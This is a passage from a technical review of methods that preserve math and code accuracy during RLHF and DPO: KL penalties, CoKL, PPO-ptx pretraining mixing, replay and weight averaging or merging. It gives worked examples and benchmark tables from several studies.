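Much of the 1.5B model's gain comes from formatting, because an answer counts only if it is in the required format. That model used the format 63% of the time on its own, and the mixed policy used it 92% of the time. At 7B, mixing solved only one more problem. On MMLU, the trained model did better without mixing at all three sizes.

The main comparison is therefore between a pair of models and a single model. Running the pair takes more compute, and Gan and Zhu propose training one model to imitate the mixture before release. The starting points also differed, with GRPO beginning from the SFT model and LAPO's trainable model from the Qwen model before the extra SFT. Gan and Zhu used a single KL coefficient, 0.01, so a better-tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

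LAPO directly compares two fixed anchors. When Gan and Zhu used the original Qwen model as the frozen half instead of the SFT model, accuracy on the Chinese school problems started much lower and never quite caught up. The SFT model was the better anchor because it had learned the answer format. The result is weaker evidence about a pretrained model without instruction training, because Qwen's developers had already trained the original to follow instructions.

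### Preference training without a reference

SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses no reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the policy's average log probability per token, and its loss pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected answer's by a fixed margin.

Without a reference, the largest updates go to pairs in which the model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the average log probabilities of two answers are −0.4 and −1.2, with β = 2 and a margin of 1. If raters chose the more probable answer, the update starts with a weight of σ(−0.6), or 0.35. If they chose the other one, the weight is σ(2.6), or 0.93. In DPO, the weight would start at 0.5 in both cases.

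This might put math at greater risk. Kim and colleagues found that DPO lowered average accuracy most when it used pairs with large probability gaps, and SimPO gives extra weight to some of those pairs. But this inference from DPO doesn't show that SimPO lowers GSM8K accuracy. In He and colleagues' chat comparisons, SimPO did better than DPO on helpfulness and worse on summarization and harmlessness, but these win rates don't measure arithmetic accuracy. A developer considering SimPO should test GSM8K and code before and after training.

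### Anchoring only the correct answers

A penalty can also apply to only some of the reference model's answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CoKL, which uses an answer key to restrict the penalty to correct solutions.

An ordinary KL penalty can be split into three parts. The first limits changes in how often the policy is right, the second preserves the mix of correct solutions, and the third preserves the mix of wrong ones. CoKL keeps only the second. Suppose the reference model solves Natalia's problem step by step 40% of the time, solves it in one line 20% of the time, and is wrong 40% of the time. A policy that raises the two correct solutions to 67% and 33% incurs no CoKL penalty, because their ratio is still two to one. The ordinary KL divergence for the same improvement is 0.51.

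An ordinary penalty therefore lowers accuracy whenever the reference is imperfect. For example, if the reference is right 60% of the time and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, then at β = 0.5 the optimal policy is right 92% of the time with the usual reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and 85% of the time with forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). With CoKL, the optimal policy is right 100% of the time. The reduction shrinks as β falls, and with reverse KL at β = 0.001 it is almost zero.

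The experiments are unusually relevant to RLHF. The researchers first trained three Qwen3 models on math, then trained them on chat prompts with a chat reward model. The penalty's reference was the math-trained model. It applied only to a store of up to 512 math prompts and not to the chat prompts. Average accuracy (%) on three math tests, including MATH-500, was:

| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
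|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | 58.6 | 69.8 |
| None | 4.1 | 35.0 | 56.0 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 41.2 | 23.6 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.3 |
| Forward KL, correct solutions only | 36.8 | 52.2 | 62.2 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 52.5 | 62.2 |

Without a penalty, chat training badly damaged the models' math. For the 1.7B model, forward KL reduced the drop in math performance from 23.5 points to 6.5 while barely lowering the chat reward. Forward KL on stored samples amounts to continued training on the reference model's solutions, so it works much like mixing in old data.

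CoKL kept about as much math accuracy as either version of forward KL, and its chat reward was higher for all three models, most clearly for the smallest. The theory doesn't fully explain these results, because it assumes a reward for correct answers on the same math prompts, and this training rewarded only chat.

Reverse KL did worst and left the 4B model with less math accuracy than no penalty. That model's chat reward was also well below the unpenalised run's, so training had probably gone wrong more generally. The researchers had chosen the reverse-KL coefficient, 0.001, using the 1.7B model. It was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one may work better.

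In principle, CoKL can also miss a drop in accuracy. If the policy in the example cut the probabilities of its two correct solutions to 6.7% and 3.3%, it would be wrong 90% of the time and still incur no penalty. In practice, the program samples eight solutions to each stored problem and, if none is correct, falls back on training the policy only on the reference model's correct solutions. This happened in 16% of groups for the 0.6B model and 3% for the 4B model. Adding an explicit penalty for falling below the reference model's accuracy gave no consistent improvement in math and lowered the chat score.

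## Does mixing in pretraining data protect more than a KL penalty?

Mixing in pretraining data protected reading comprehension in OpenAI's early chat models better than any KL penalty the team tried. There is less evidence for math, and it is less direct. There is very little for code. How well mixing protects an ability depends a lot on whether the mixed-in text includes examples of it.

### One training step of PPO-ptx

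Ouyang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 for InstructGPT, the chat models they built from GPT-3. PPO-ptx tries to maximize:

average of [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of ln π(t)

The first average is the usual RLHF objective, taken over chat prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second is taken over pretraining texts t, where ln π(t) is the log probability the policy assigns to the whole text. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

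With the InstructGPT settings, a training step goes as follows:

1. The policy answers 512 chat prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty, with β = 0.02.
2. The program splits the answers into eight minibatches of 64.
3. For each minibatch, it computes the PPO gradient and stores it in a buffer.
4. It computes the gradient of the log likelihood of some pretraining text, drawn at random from GPT-3's own training data. It multiplies this gradient by γ = 27.8 and adds it to the same buffer.
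5. The optimizer updates the weights using the sum.

The run uses eight pretraining texts for every sampled answer, or 512 for a minibatch of 64 answers. With 256,000 answers in total, it makes 4,000 updates and uses about two million pretraining texts.

The second gradient gets stronger as the policy loses an ability. Suppose a pretraining text contains "48 + 24 = 72". The gradient raises the score (logit) of the token "72" in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gives that token. If chat training lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, 1 − p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the gradient on that logit becomes five times as strong.

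Using more pretraining text at the same γ makes this gradient less noisy without changing its average size. With four texts per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so the policy was still forgetting. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that still doubled training time compared with no mixing.

### What mixing repaired in InstructGPT

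These are some of the scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. Few-shot prompts include solved examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
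| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible continuation of a scene. With few-shot prompts, mixing in pretraining data recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx did better than GPT-3.

Zero-shot DROP is the exception, where mixing recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. For the 6-billion-parameter model, mixing lowered the score further, from 12.34 to 10.64. Much of this loss may have come from a change in the form of the answers. A separate SFT model, trained without RL, scored 15.79 on zero-shot DROP but 35.85 with examples in the prompt, slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task when the prompt showed what an answer should look like.

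This is plausible because DROP uses an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the reply "People aged 25 to 44 were second" is correct, but only three of its seven words are in the reference, so it scores 0.6. A model that has learned to reply in sentences therefore scores lower even if it can read and count as well as before.

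Mixing had little effect on human ratings overall, but it undid some of the gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 175B PPO model gave true and informative answers 75.2% of the time, and the PPO-ptx model 68.9%. For the 1.3B models, the figures were 52.4% and 28.5%. Web text contains these misconceptions, and raising its likelihood presumably brings some of them back. The same could happen with wrong calculations posted online.

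### Raising γ or raising β

Ouyang and colleagues compared the two protections on their 1.3B model, using SQuADv2 and DROP. With γ at 20 or more, the policy recovered its losses on both. The reward model's scores fell as γ rose, but human ratings hardly changed.

They then set γ to zero and raised β instead, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2.0, 100 times the default, neither benchmark fully recovered, and the reward dropped a lot. They also report that changing the reference from the SFT model to GPT-3 made little difference.

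The swap helps explain the failure. GPT-3 had, by definition, the scores the team wanted to restore, so a policy that matched it on every possible prompt would have recovered them. But the penalty compared the two models only on prompts from OpenAI's customers, and apparently a policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts while being much worse at answering questions about passages.

The comparison favours mixing in some ways. The PPO-ptx runs processed far more text and took twice as long. The team also chose γ using the same two benchmarks, so the results on translation and HellaSwag are a fairer test. A β of 2.0 may also have made PPO unstable instead of keeping the policy close to the reference model, since Wen and colleagues saw training collapse at 0.5 with a different reward model. The PPO baseline had some protection too, because the SFT model it started from had been trained on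 a mixture with 10% pretraining data.

PPO-ptx still needs its KL penalty, because the poor human ratings at β = 0, mentioned earlier, came from runs that mixed in pretraining data. Training on pretraining text doesn't directly stop the policy from drifting toward chat answers that the reward model scores wrongly. For example, the policy can learn to give a polished but wrong answer of 24 in chat while still predicting the correct 72 in web pages.

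The protection from mixing also weakened with longer training. When the team doubled the training length to 512,000 answers, using three random seeds, the 1.3B policy scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 at the start of training and slightly lower at the end.

### How far DROP can stand in for mathematics

The InstructGPT suite covered reading, common sense, translation, summarization, sentiment, truthfulness, toxicity and bias. It had no math or code benchmark.

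DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over the Content of Paragraphs) comes closest, because its questions often require counting, comparing or subtracting numbers in a passage. In one example, the passage lists a city's population by age group (12.0% under 18, 55.2% from 18 to 24, 15.3% from 25 to 44, and so on), and the model has to rank the percentages to find the second-largest group, "25 to 44".

This is a small part of what GSM8K tests. In Natalia's problem, the model must first calculate 24 and then use it in a second calculation, and many GSM8K problems need more steps. The DROP evaluation cut off each answer at the first line break, so the model could not show working over several lines. DROP is therefore fair evidence about simple operations on numbers in a text, but weak evidence about multi-step arithmetic.

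Results on DROP are hardly evidence about code, because a DROP answer can earn partial credit for sharing a few words with the correct answer, while one wrong token in a HumanEval program can make it fail every test.

### Why old text can reach what a chat penalty misses

A toy model has two adjustable weights, u and v, which both start at zero. Its chat style depends on u + v, while its arithmetic depends only on v and gets worse as v moves away from zero. The chat reward rises until u + v reaches 2, and ordinary training moves both weights equally.

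| Training | u | v | Change in chat style | Damage to arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reward alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| KL penalty on chat prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic text mixed in | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A KL penalty on chat prompts can only limit u + v. It is the same at (1, 1) and (2, 0), so it can halve the damage only by halving the improvement in chat. Mixing in arithmetic text pushes v back toward zero, and the chat reward then moves u further to compensate.

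This works only if the model has another way to make the same change. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this with a 6-million-parameter model. They trained it on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing its predictions on English. After modest pretraining, it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. After pretraining on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, it had no spare capacity, and every gain in one language made it worse at the other.

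Many small open models have also trained on far more text than their size would suggest, so mixing may protect them less than it protected InstructGPT. However, Marek and colleagues also varied model size and training length, and found that whether they used old data at all mattered more than model size.

### How much math is in random web text?

Randomly sampled pretraining data protects abilities in proportion to how often they appear in it. If one text in 1,000 contained a worked calculation, a batch of 512 random texts would include none about 60% of the time, so most updates would do nothing specific to protect arithmetic.

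The average loss on pretraining text can also hide the damage, just as an average KL divergence can. Suppose math makes up 1% of the tokens, and chat training cuts the probability the policy assigns to each correct math token by 40%. The average loss rises by only about 0.005 per token, which is easy to overlook in the noise. To detect the damage, a developer needs to measure the loss on math and code separately.

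Pretraining text also differs in format from the math and code tasks. A web page that discusses percentages is not much like a chat prompt asking for a worked solution, and a file from a code repository differs from a HumanEval answer. Training on such text may preserve the model's knowledge without preserving its habit of using that knowledge in a reply, as the zero-shot DROP results suggest. Text in the format of the SFT data, such as solved problems, would protect that habit more directly.

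The best evidence that old data protects math in RLHF comes from an experiment of this kind, the CoKL study in the previous section. Its forward KL penalty on at most 512 stored math prompts prevented more than half of the loss in math accuracy. The store could be this small because everything in it was relevant. A sample of random web text might need to be thousands of times larger to contain as many solved problems.

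### Replay against weight averaging

Lin and colleagues tested experience replay, which mixes old training data in with the new. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public, and rejection sampling instead of PPO. The model generated 32 answers to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. They then fine-tuned the starting model on the chosen answers, together with 0.25 to 4 times as much pretraining text.

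At similar rewards, replaying pretraining data preserved more reading comprehension performance than weight averaging did, but weight averaging preserved more performance on commonsense question answering and translation. The comparison did not include math or code tests.

Lin and colleagues blame the size of the pretraining set. The chosen answers came to 400 million tokens, so replaying four times as much pretraining data used 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion. (Their paper gives smaller shares, 0.01% and 0.03%, which don't match these counts.) Such a small sample may have contained almost no examples of some abilities.

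Coverage can't be the whole explanation, since a random 1.6 billion tokens should closely resemble the full set. There may also have been too little replay per update. Lin and colleagues tried at most four times as much replayed data as new data, and in the InstructGPT runs, four pretraining texts per answer were too few to stop the pretraining loss from rising. However, the first ratio counts tokens and the second counts texts.

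Averaging also adds almost no computation, whereas replay at this level requires processing five times as much text. But Lin and colleagues never compared replay directly with a KL penalty. They compared each with averaging, using different training algorithms, so we can't tell from their results which protects more.

### Likelihood or KL on the old text

Choosing between mixing and a KL penalty involves two separate decisions, which text to use and how to preserve the model's behavior on it. PPO-ptx raises the likelihood of pretraining text, while the usual penalty limits KL divergence on chat answers. A developer can also penalize KL divergence on pretraining text, and Marek and colleagues compared this with raising the text's likelihood.

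On text sampled from the original model π₀, the KL penalty and the likelihood term have the same average gradient. The KL divergence from π₀ to the current model π is the average of ln π₀(t) − ln π(t) over texts t sampled from π₀. The first term doesn't depend on π, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the average of ln π(t), which is the likelihood term. The KL version is less noisy because it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token instead of using only the probability of the sampled one.

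The likelihood term and the KL term have different effects on text from another source. Suppose the original model follows "48 + 24 =" with a plain number 80% of the time and with a dollar sign, which starts a typeset formula, 20% of the time. In the other text, 70% of such sums have a dollar sign. The likelihood term is optimized when the model's dollar-sign probability rises to 70%, and the KL term when it stays at 20%. At the start of training, the KL term therefore has zero gradient, while the likelihood term immediately moves the model toward the other text's patterns.

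Experiments by Marek and colleagues support this. They pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on general web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Both kinds of replay prevented most of the forgetting, and the KL penalty worked slightly better. They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta hasn't released Llama's pretraining data, so they substituted data from another model family, OLMo 3. With this data, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, but the likelihood term led to more forgetting than no replay.

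OpenAI used GPT-3's own pretraining data for PPO-ptx. Developers who build on someone else's open model often don't have its pretraining data, and mixing in whatever web text is available instead could harm the abilities they want to keep.

The model can also write the replay text itself. Given only a start-of-document marker, the Llama model produced texts that looked like pretraining data, even though it had since learned to chat. The first three samples were the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program. A KL penalty on this self-written text worked as well as one on the OLMo data. Replay need not double the training time, because the replay batches in these experiments were generally a quarter of the size of the new ones, whereas PPO-ptx used eight times as many replay examples as answers.

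These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, and the Llama experiment measured forgetting on three tests of science, general knowledge and common sense. The only direct test of arithmetic used a toy model with 2 million parameters, which learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Each new task erased the earlier ones unless training also replayed examples the model had written itself, which preserved them all.

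### Pretraining text in later models

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), from Alibaba, comes closest to answering the question for math and code. It describes PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and an added pretraining gradient. It reports that the KL penalty was enough to prevent an alignment tax on benchmarks "not strictly code or math in nature", such as those for common sense and reading comprehension.

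This implies that math and code needed more than the KL penalty, presumably the pretraining gradient. It would also mean that the KL penalty was enough for reading comprehension in Qwen, although it had failed there in InstructGPT. The Qwen team limits the finding to one reward model and gives no figures for it. The 14B chat model solved 60.1% of GSM8K problems and 43.9% of HumanEval, but without a matching run that left out the pretraining data, we can't tell how much that data helped.

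The Qwen developers found that pretraining data has to far outnumber the PPO data to have an effect. They also found that too small a pretraining coefficient barely reduces the alignment tax, while too large a coefficient keeps the policy from learning behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

Other teams chose very different amounts. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining loss with a coefficient of 0.5 and a KL coefficient of 0.01. It used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data, which is a sixteenth of the InstructGPT ratio if both counts use the same units. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) includes the same kind of loss in PPO-max, a recipe meant to stabilize PPO. A pretraining-loss coefficient doesn't carry over to another program, for much the same reason that β doesn't, because the balance depends on the scale of the reward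 and on how the program averages the likelihood.

Mixing has also been used with rewards from automatic checks. *Kimi K2* (2025) presents an open model with a trillion parameters, trained with RL in real and simulated environments. According to an online summary, also titled *kimi K2*, the rewards came from checkable math, logic and coding tasks and from the model's own grading of subjective ones. The summary also says that a PTX loss helped to preserve high-quality pretraining knowledge. Mixing in selected high-quality text could avoid the shortage of math in a random sample. But the final model's strength doesn't show that the PTX loss was responsible, since much else went into its training.

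Some developers now mix pretraining and post-training data well before SFT. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models trained, from the start of the long-context stage, on a mix of long pretraining texts, chat-format examples of agents at work, instruction-following data and reasoning data. Later training may then disturb less of what the models have learned, but the early mixing doesn't protect them during RLHF itself.

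### Likelihood terms in DPO

DPO can also include an added likelihood term, but for a different purpose. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

Suppose for simplicity that each answer is a single token, that the correct answer to Natalia's problem is the chosen one, and that both answers start with a probability of 20%. If DPO then moves the chosen answer to 10% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss with β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the correct answer is now half as likely.

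*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a remedy in which Meta's team added the negative log likelihood of the chosen answer, multiplied by 0.2, to the DPO loss (β = 0.1). In the example, the added term rises from 0.32 to 0.46, so the total rises from 1.02 to 1.05 and the change no longer lowers the loss. The team said it aimed to keep the desired format and stop the probability of chosen answers from falling. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) uses the same kind of term, with a weight of 1, to train a small model that grades other models' answers.

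This trains the model further on the preference data rather than replaying old data. It can protect math if the chosen answers include correct solutions, but it can do harm if raters chose a wrong one. It does nothing directly for Python if none of the preference pairs contain Python code.

A higher β is the other option within DPO. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports a β of 0.5, five times Llama 3's, with the SFT model as the reference and no division by answer length. Even this higher value restrains the model only through the prompts in the preference data.

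## Can averaging weights with the earlier model restore accuracy?

Averaging weights with the earlier model can restore accuracy lost during RLHF, but it tends to pull every ability back toward the earlier model's level, including those that RLHF improved. Averaging did best in the main comparison with other protections, but that comparison tested only reading, common sense and translation. Direct results on math and code are mixed.

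### The formula and the mixing ratio

The averaged model's weights are:

θ_avg = (1 − α) × θ_0 + α × θ

Here θ_0 is the weights before RLHF (normally the SFT model's), θ is the weights after it, and α is the RLHF model's share, between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each parameter separately, and the averaged model keeps a fraction α of the change that RLHF made. For example, if a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.54 after it, the average at α = 0.25 is 0.51. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses a version of the formula for several models, with shares that add up to 1.

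Averaging produces a single model the same size as each original, so it takes no more compute to run than either one. Averaging also needs no further training, which makes α much easier to tune than β, since each value of β tested needs its own training run.

A developer can compute the mixtures, test each one on held-out math, code and chat prompts, and choose the largest α that keeps math and code accuracy acceptable. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses a validation set to choose among 21 values of a similar merging coefficient.

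Tuning the averaging ratios on one ability doesn't protect the others. Lin and colleagues tried AdaMerging, an existing method that uses labelled examples to fit a separate ratio for each layer. When they fitted the ratios for 26 layers on reading comprehension, the averaged model did poorly on common-sense questions.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a general setting and report that it reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward. By their formula, the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights, which seems surprisingly little to preserve the full reward. The 0.2 may instead be the SFT model's share, so a developer should also test 0.8.

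### Why averaging works at all

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a network that performs poorly. One network might use its first internal unit for addition and its second for punctuation, while the other does the reverse. In the average, each unit would do half of each job. Two models fine-tuned from the same start mostly avoid this problem because their units keep similar roles. Researchers have found that the models on a straight line between two such models usually perform well, a property they call linear mode connectivity. This finding is empirical and depends on the two models staying fairly close together.

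The effect of combining weights also depends on the training method. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* trained small GPT-2 models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness data, then added the two weight changes together. The helpfulness score fell from 0.668 to 0.641 with DPO, but from 0.631 to 0.521 with SFT. The two DPO changes overlapped much less than the two SFT changes, so they interfered less with each other.

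If RLHF changes the weights only slightly, averaging them with the earlier model's weights moves each logit roughly in proportion to α, the weight given to the RLHF model. This has about the same effect as averaging the two models' logits, as Gan and Zhu did in LAPO. In the two-answer example, the mixture is proportional to π_0^(1−α) × π^α. If π is the optimum for a KL penalty with coefficient β, it is proportional to π_0 × exp(r/β). The mixture is then proportional to π_0 × exp(αr/β), which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/α.

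The table starts from a run at β = 0.1 and gives the probability of the correct answer:

| α | Equivalent β | Wrong answer scores higher | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (RLHF model) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0 (SFT model) | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under this approximation, averaging the weights after training has the same effect as training with a stronger KL penalty, and it shrinks helpful and harmful changes by the same factor.

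Averaging could still do better than early stopping, because part of the change in the weights is noise. Suppose the useful change grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while the noise grows with the square root of that number, as in a random walk. Stopping a quarter of the way through leaves 25% of the useful change but 50% of the noise. Finishing the run and averaging at α = 0.25 leaves 25% of both. If the damage to arithmetic comes mostly from noise, the averaged model should be more accurate at arithmetic than the early-stopped one for the same gain in chat.

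Accuracy falls when the weights are moved far past the trained model along the straight line from the earlier one. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) applied more than 100% of the weight change between Google's pretrained Gemma-3-12B and its finished chat version. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH was 55.8% at 100% of the change, 55.1% at 110%, 33.9% at 150% and 0.6% at 200%.

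### Averaging against the other protections

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with other methods on OpenLLaMA-3B. They fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, then used the same rejection sampling as in their replay test, with a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation scores fell steadily, while common-sense accuracy first rose and then fell.

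They tried to reduce these losses in several ways:

- early stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- L1 and L2 penalties, which charge for the size of the change in each weight
- LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights
- distillation, which penalises differences between the trained and original models' output probabilities
- averaging with the starting model at various values of α
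- a moving average of the weights during training

The experiments varied the strength of each method and plotted the reward against the retained abilities. Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Weight averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods.

A separate comparison used PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Higher coefficients reduced forgetting, but weight averaging retained much more ability at the same reward. This is the most direct evidence for preferring averaging to a KL penalty, but the PPO runs were unstable. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward, and at the chosen settings the researchers ran three random seeds and kept the best models. The KL penalty might have performed better with more stable PPO training.

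None of the tests in the paper or its appendices measures math or code, though DROP again comes closest. Replaying old data preserved more reading comprehension than averaging did.

Lin and colleagues also tested averaging on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers had built from Mistral-7B with SFT and then DPO. They averaged its weights with those of its SFT version and used an open preference model to score the answers. Averaging again retained more of the earlier abilities for a given preference score.

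### Feature diversity and layer-wise ratios

Linear mode connectivity explains why averaging doesn't ruin a model, but not why the average might be more accurate than both original models. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on features, the patterns that a model uses to reach an answer. For Natalia's problem, one model might add because of the phrase "in the two months", while another adds because of the list of separate sales. If either clue can mislead, a model that uses both should be right more often.

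Their theory describes two simple classifiers. Each uses n features, and n_o of these are common to both. Each feature fails with probability p. A single classifier's accuracy increases with:

(1 − p) × √n

For two classifiers with similar tasks, the averaged classifier's accuracy increases in the same way with:

√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + n_o)

Setting the two expressions equal shows that the average does as well as a single classifier with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. If each model has ten features, the average matches a classifier with 20 features when the models share none, and about 13 when they share five. When they share all ten, it matches a classifier with ten, so averaging adds nothing. Averaging also doesn't help if the two tasks have nothing in common, because features for one task carry no information about the other.

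An RLHF model starts as a copy of the SFT model and probably keeps most of its features, so the theory predicts at most a modest benefit from averaging their weights. The theory also assumes independent features and a single layer, whereas OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers.

Lin and colleagues expected averaging to help most in the early layers, where chat and other tasks need similar basic features, such as good representations of words. They averaged one group of layers at a time (1–8, 9–17 or 18–26) and kept the RLHF weights in the rest. Averaging the early layers raised both the reward and the scores on language tests, whether the model had been trained with rejection sampling, DPO or PPO.

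This led them to heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each part of the network its own ratio:

1. The developer trains the RLHF model as usual and chooses an overall ratio α.
2. The RLHF model answers the training prompts, and the developer keeps about 2,000 high-reward answers.
3. The program divides the layers into three groups, with ratios that must average α.
4. It adjusts the three ratios to make the averaged model as likely as possible to produce the high-reward answers.

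HMA needs no data from the abilities it is meant to protect. It relies on the fixed average to limit forgetting and uses the three ratios only to recover reward. With six or nine groups instead of three, the reward rose slightly but reading comprehension fell, so the extra ratios led to overfitting.

For Zephyr-7B-β, HMA raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. Zephyr-7B-Gemma improved on the same tests by 0.2, 1.3 and 0.6 points. These small gains suggest that averaging needn't reduce chat quality, but they don't show whether the early layers are also the best place to average for multi-step arithmetic.

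### What merging did to math and code

Lu and colleagues at Alibaba did test math and code. They ran DPO on three models and then merged each with its earlier version. Linear merging simply averages the weights. DARE first discards a random part of each model's change from the pretrained weights and scales up the rest. TIES keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts where a parameter increased in one model and decreased in the other. The last two rows of the table show online versions, which merge during training.

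| Training | Qwen1.5-1.8B math | Code | Qwen1.5-7B math | Code | Llama-3-8B-Instruct math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 37.3 | 7.8 | 65.5 | 23.0 | 67.8 | 39.5 |
| DPO | 37.8 | 8.4 | 69.3 | 22.1 | 68.3 | 39.3 |
| DPO, linear merge | 36.1 | 8.4 | 68.1 | 24.0 | 67.2 | 39.1 |
| DPO, DARE merge | 35.4 | 8.1 | 67.5 | 23.3 | 67.3 | 39.0 |
| DPO, TIES merge | 36.2 | 8.2 | 67.1 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 39.6 |
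| DPO with OnDARE | 36.5 | 7.8 | 69.4 | 22.9 | 68.4 | 38.0 |
| DPO with OnTIES | 35.8 | 7.8 | 67.1 | 22.2 | 68.2 | 38.6 |

For Qwen1.5-7B, DPO raised the math score by 3.8 points and lowered the code score by 0.9. Linear merging more than reversed the drop in code but reduced the gain in math by 1.2 points. It also erased DPO's improvement in chat, lowering the AlpacaEval 2 score from 11.66 to 10.01, slightly below the SFT model's 10.71.

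The individual benchmarks show the exchange more clearly:

| Qwen1.5-7B | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.4 | 32.2 | 19.3 |
| DPO | 58.8 | 28.6 | 21.3 |
| DPO, linear merge | 56.3 | 32.2 | 21.1 |

DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K and HumanEval but lowered it on MBPP. Merging undid the GSM8K gain and the MBPP loss, but left the HumanEval gain almost unchanged. A developer who tested code only on HumanEval would have missed the MBPP loss and seen no reason to merge.

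These differences are small, and chance could explain some of them. The gain on GSM8K was about 32 of 1,319 problems. Lu and colleagues also picked the best of five mixing weights for each model, which favours the merged models slightly.

The other two models had no clear loss in math or code accuracy to reverse, and merging mostly made them a little worse. Linear merging left both with math scores about a point below those of their parent models. All three types of merge lowered math scores for all three models, so a developer whose DPO run has improved math should check that merging doesn't undo the improvement.

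### Merging at every training step

Lu and colleagues argue that a merge after training can only trade between two fixed models, whereas merging during training can steer the policy toward a better one. Their online merging optimizer changes the way the training program updates the weights. It needs the difference between the SFT model and the pretrained model, which they call the SFT model's delta. With the OnDARE version, training proceeds as follows:

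1. Before training, the program subtracts the pretrained weights from the SFT weights and stores the result.
2. At each step, it computes the update that the Adam optimizer would normally make.
3. It keeps a random selection of the entries in this update and sets the rest to zero. It does the same to the stored delta.
4. It multiplies the reduced update by 1 − α and the reduced delta by α, and adds both to the current weights.

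In this method, α is the share of the SFT delta. In step 3, the OnTIES version keeps the largest entries. Where the update and the delta have opposite signs, it also uses only the larger of the two.

The best α for the smallest model was only 5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose a parameter was 0.50 in the pretrained model and 0.52 in the SFT model, and Adam's update is 0.000001. The delta is 0.02, which α scales down to 0.00000001, or 1% of the update. Adam's updates often change direction and partly cancel, but the delta always pushes the same way, so even a tiny addition can matter over a long run. When α was too large, training collapsed, and one run's benchmark average fell to 7.4.

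The optimizer adds more of the delta from the pretrained model to the SFT model. When the policy is already at the SFT model, this pushes it further in the same direction and doesn't pull it back to the SFT model. This may strengthen what SFT taught, but unlike ordinary averaging or a KL penalty, it doesn't limit total drift.

The table above shows little benefit for math and code. Compared with ordinary DPO, OnDARE changed math scores by −1.3, +0.1 and +0.1 points for the three models, and code scores by −0.6, +0.8 and −1.3. OnDARE had the highest benchmark average for every model, but most of Llama's gain came from answering in a single language, and most of the smallest model's came from reading comprehension. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality, OnDARE left the first model's score at 4.8 and raised the other two from 11.7 to 11.9 and from 24.1 to 24.9. OnTIES scored 4.9, 12.6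 and 25.7.

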